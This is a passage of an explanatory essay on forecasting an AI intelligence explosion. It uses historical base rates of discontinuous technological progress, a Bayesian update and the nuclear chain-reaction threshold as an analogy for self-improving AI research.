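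Runaway growth could also begin before AI matches people at everything. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026), the blogger jefftk notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027. The group changed its estimate because of recent progress in automating AI research. That progress is more relevant evidence than a Turing test, but the estimate is still a forecast about a feedback loop whose strength nobody has measured well.

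### How often technology jumps

Past technologies give a rough idea of how often progress jumps ahead of its trend. In *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts searched the histories of dozens of measures, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. It found ten events that each advanced at least one measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. That is about one such jump per measure every thousand years, or a 1 percent chance per decade. The true rate for an ordinary technology is probably lower, because the researchers looked for measures that seemed likely to have jumped.

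Some of these jumps made little difference to the world. The steamship *Great Eastern* was far larger than any ship before it but failed commercially. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT and changed international politics.

The base rate applies best to a sudden leap by one AI system far beyond its predecessors. It is less useful for predicting an explosion that happens through many quick, modest improvements. The rise of farming and of industry are closer comparisons for that kind of acceleration, but two cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

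A forecaster should start near the base rate and move away from it as far as the evidence for a new mechanism justifies. If that evidence were 20 times as likely to appear when a jump in progress was coming as when it was not, a 1 percent chance of a jump would rise to about 17 percent. That ratio is hard to estimate because people propose many more mechanisms for sudden progress than ever work.

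Nuclear weapons show when a mechanism should outweigh the historical record. An atomic bomb would have looked almost impossible to anyone judging by centuries of slow improvement in explosives. But a chain reaction grows if each split nucleus causes more than one further split on average, and by the end of 1942 physicists had built a reactor that crossed this threshold. The case for runaway AI also depends on a threshold, but the estimates of λ/β do not settle whether AI research is above it. The mechanism is therefore a reason for an estimate well above 1 percent per decade, but it does not yet justify the confidence physicists could have in a chain reaction after 1942.
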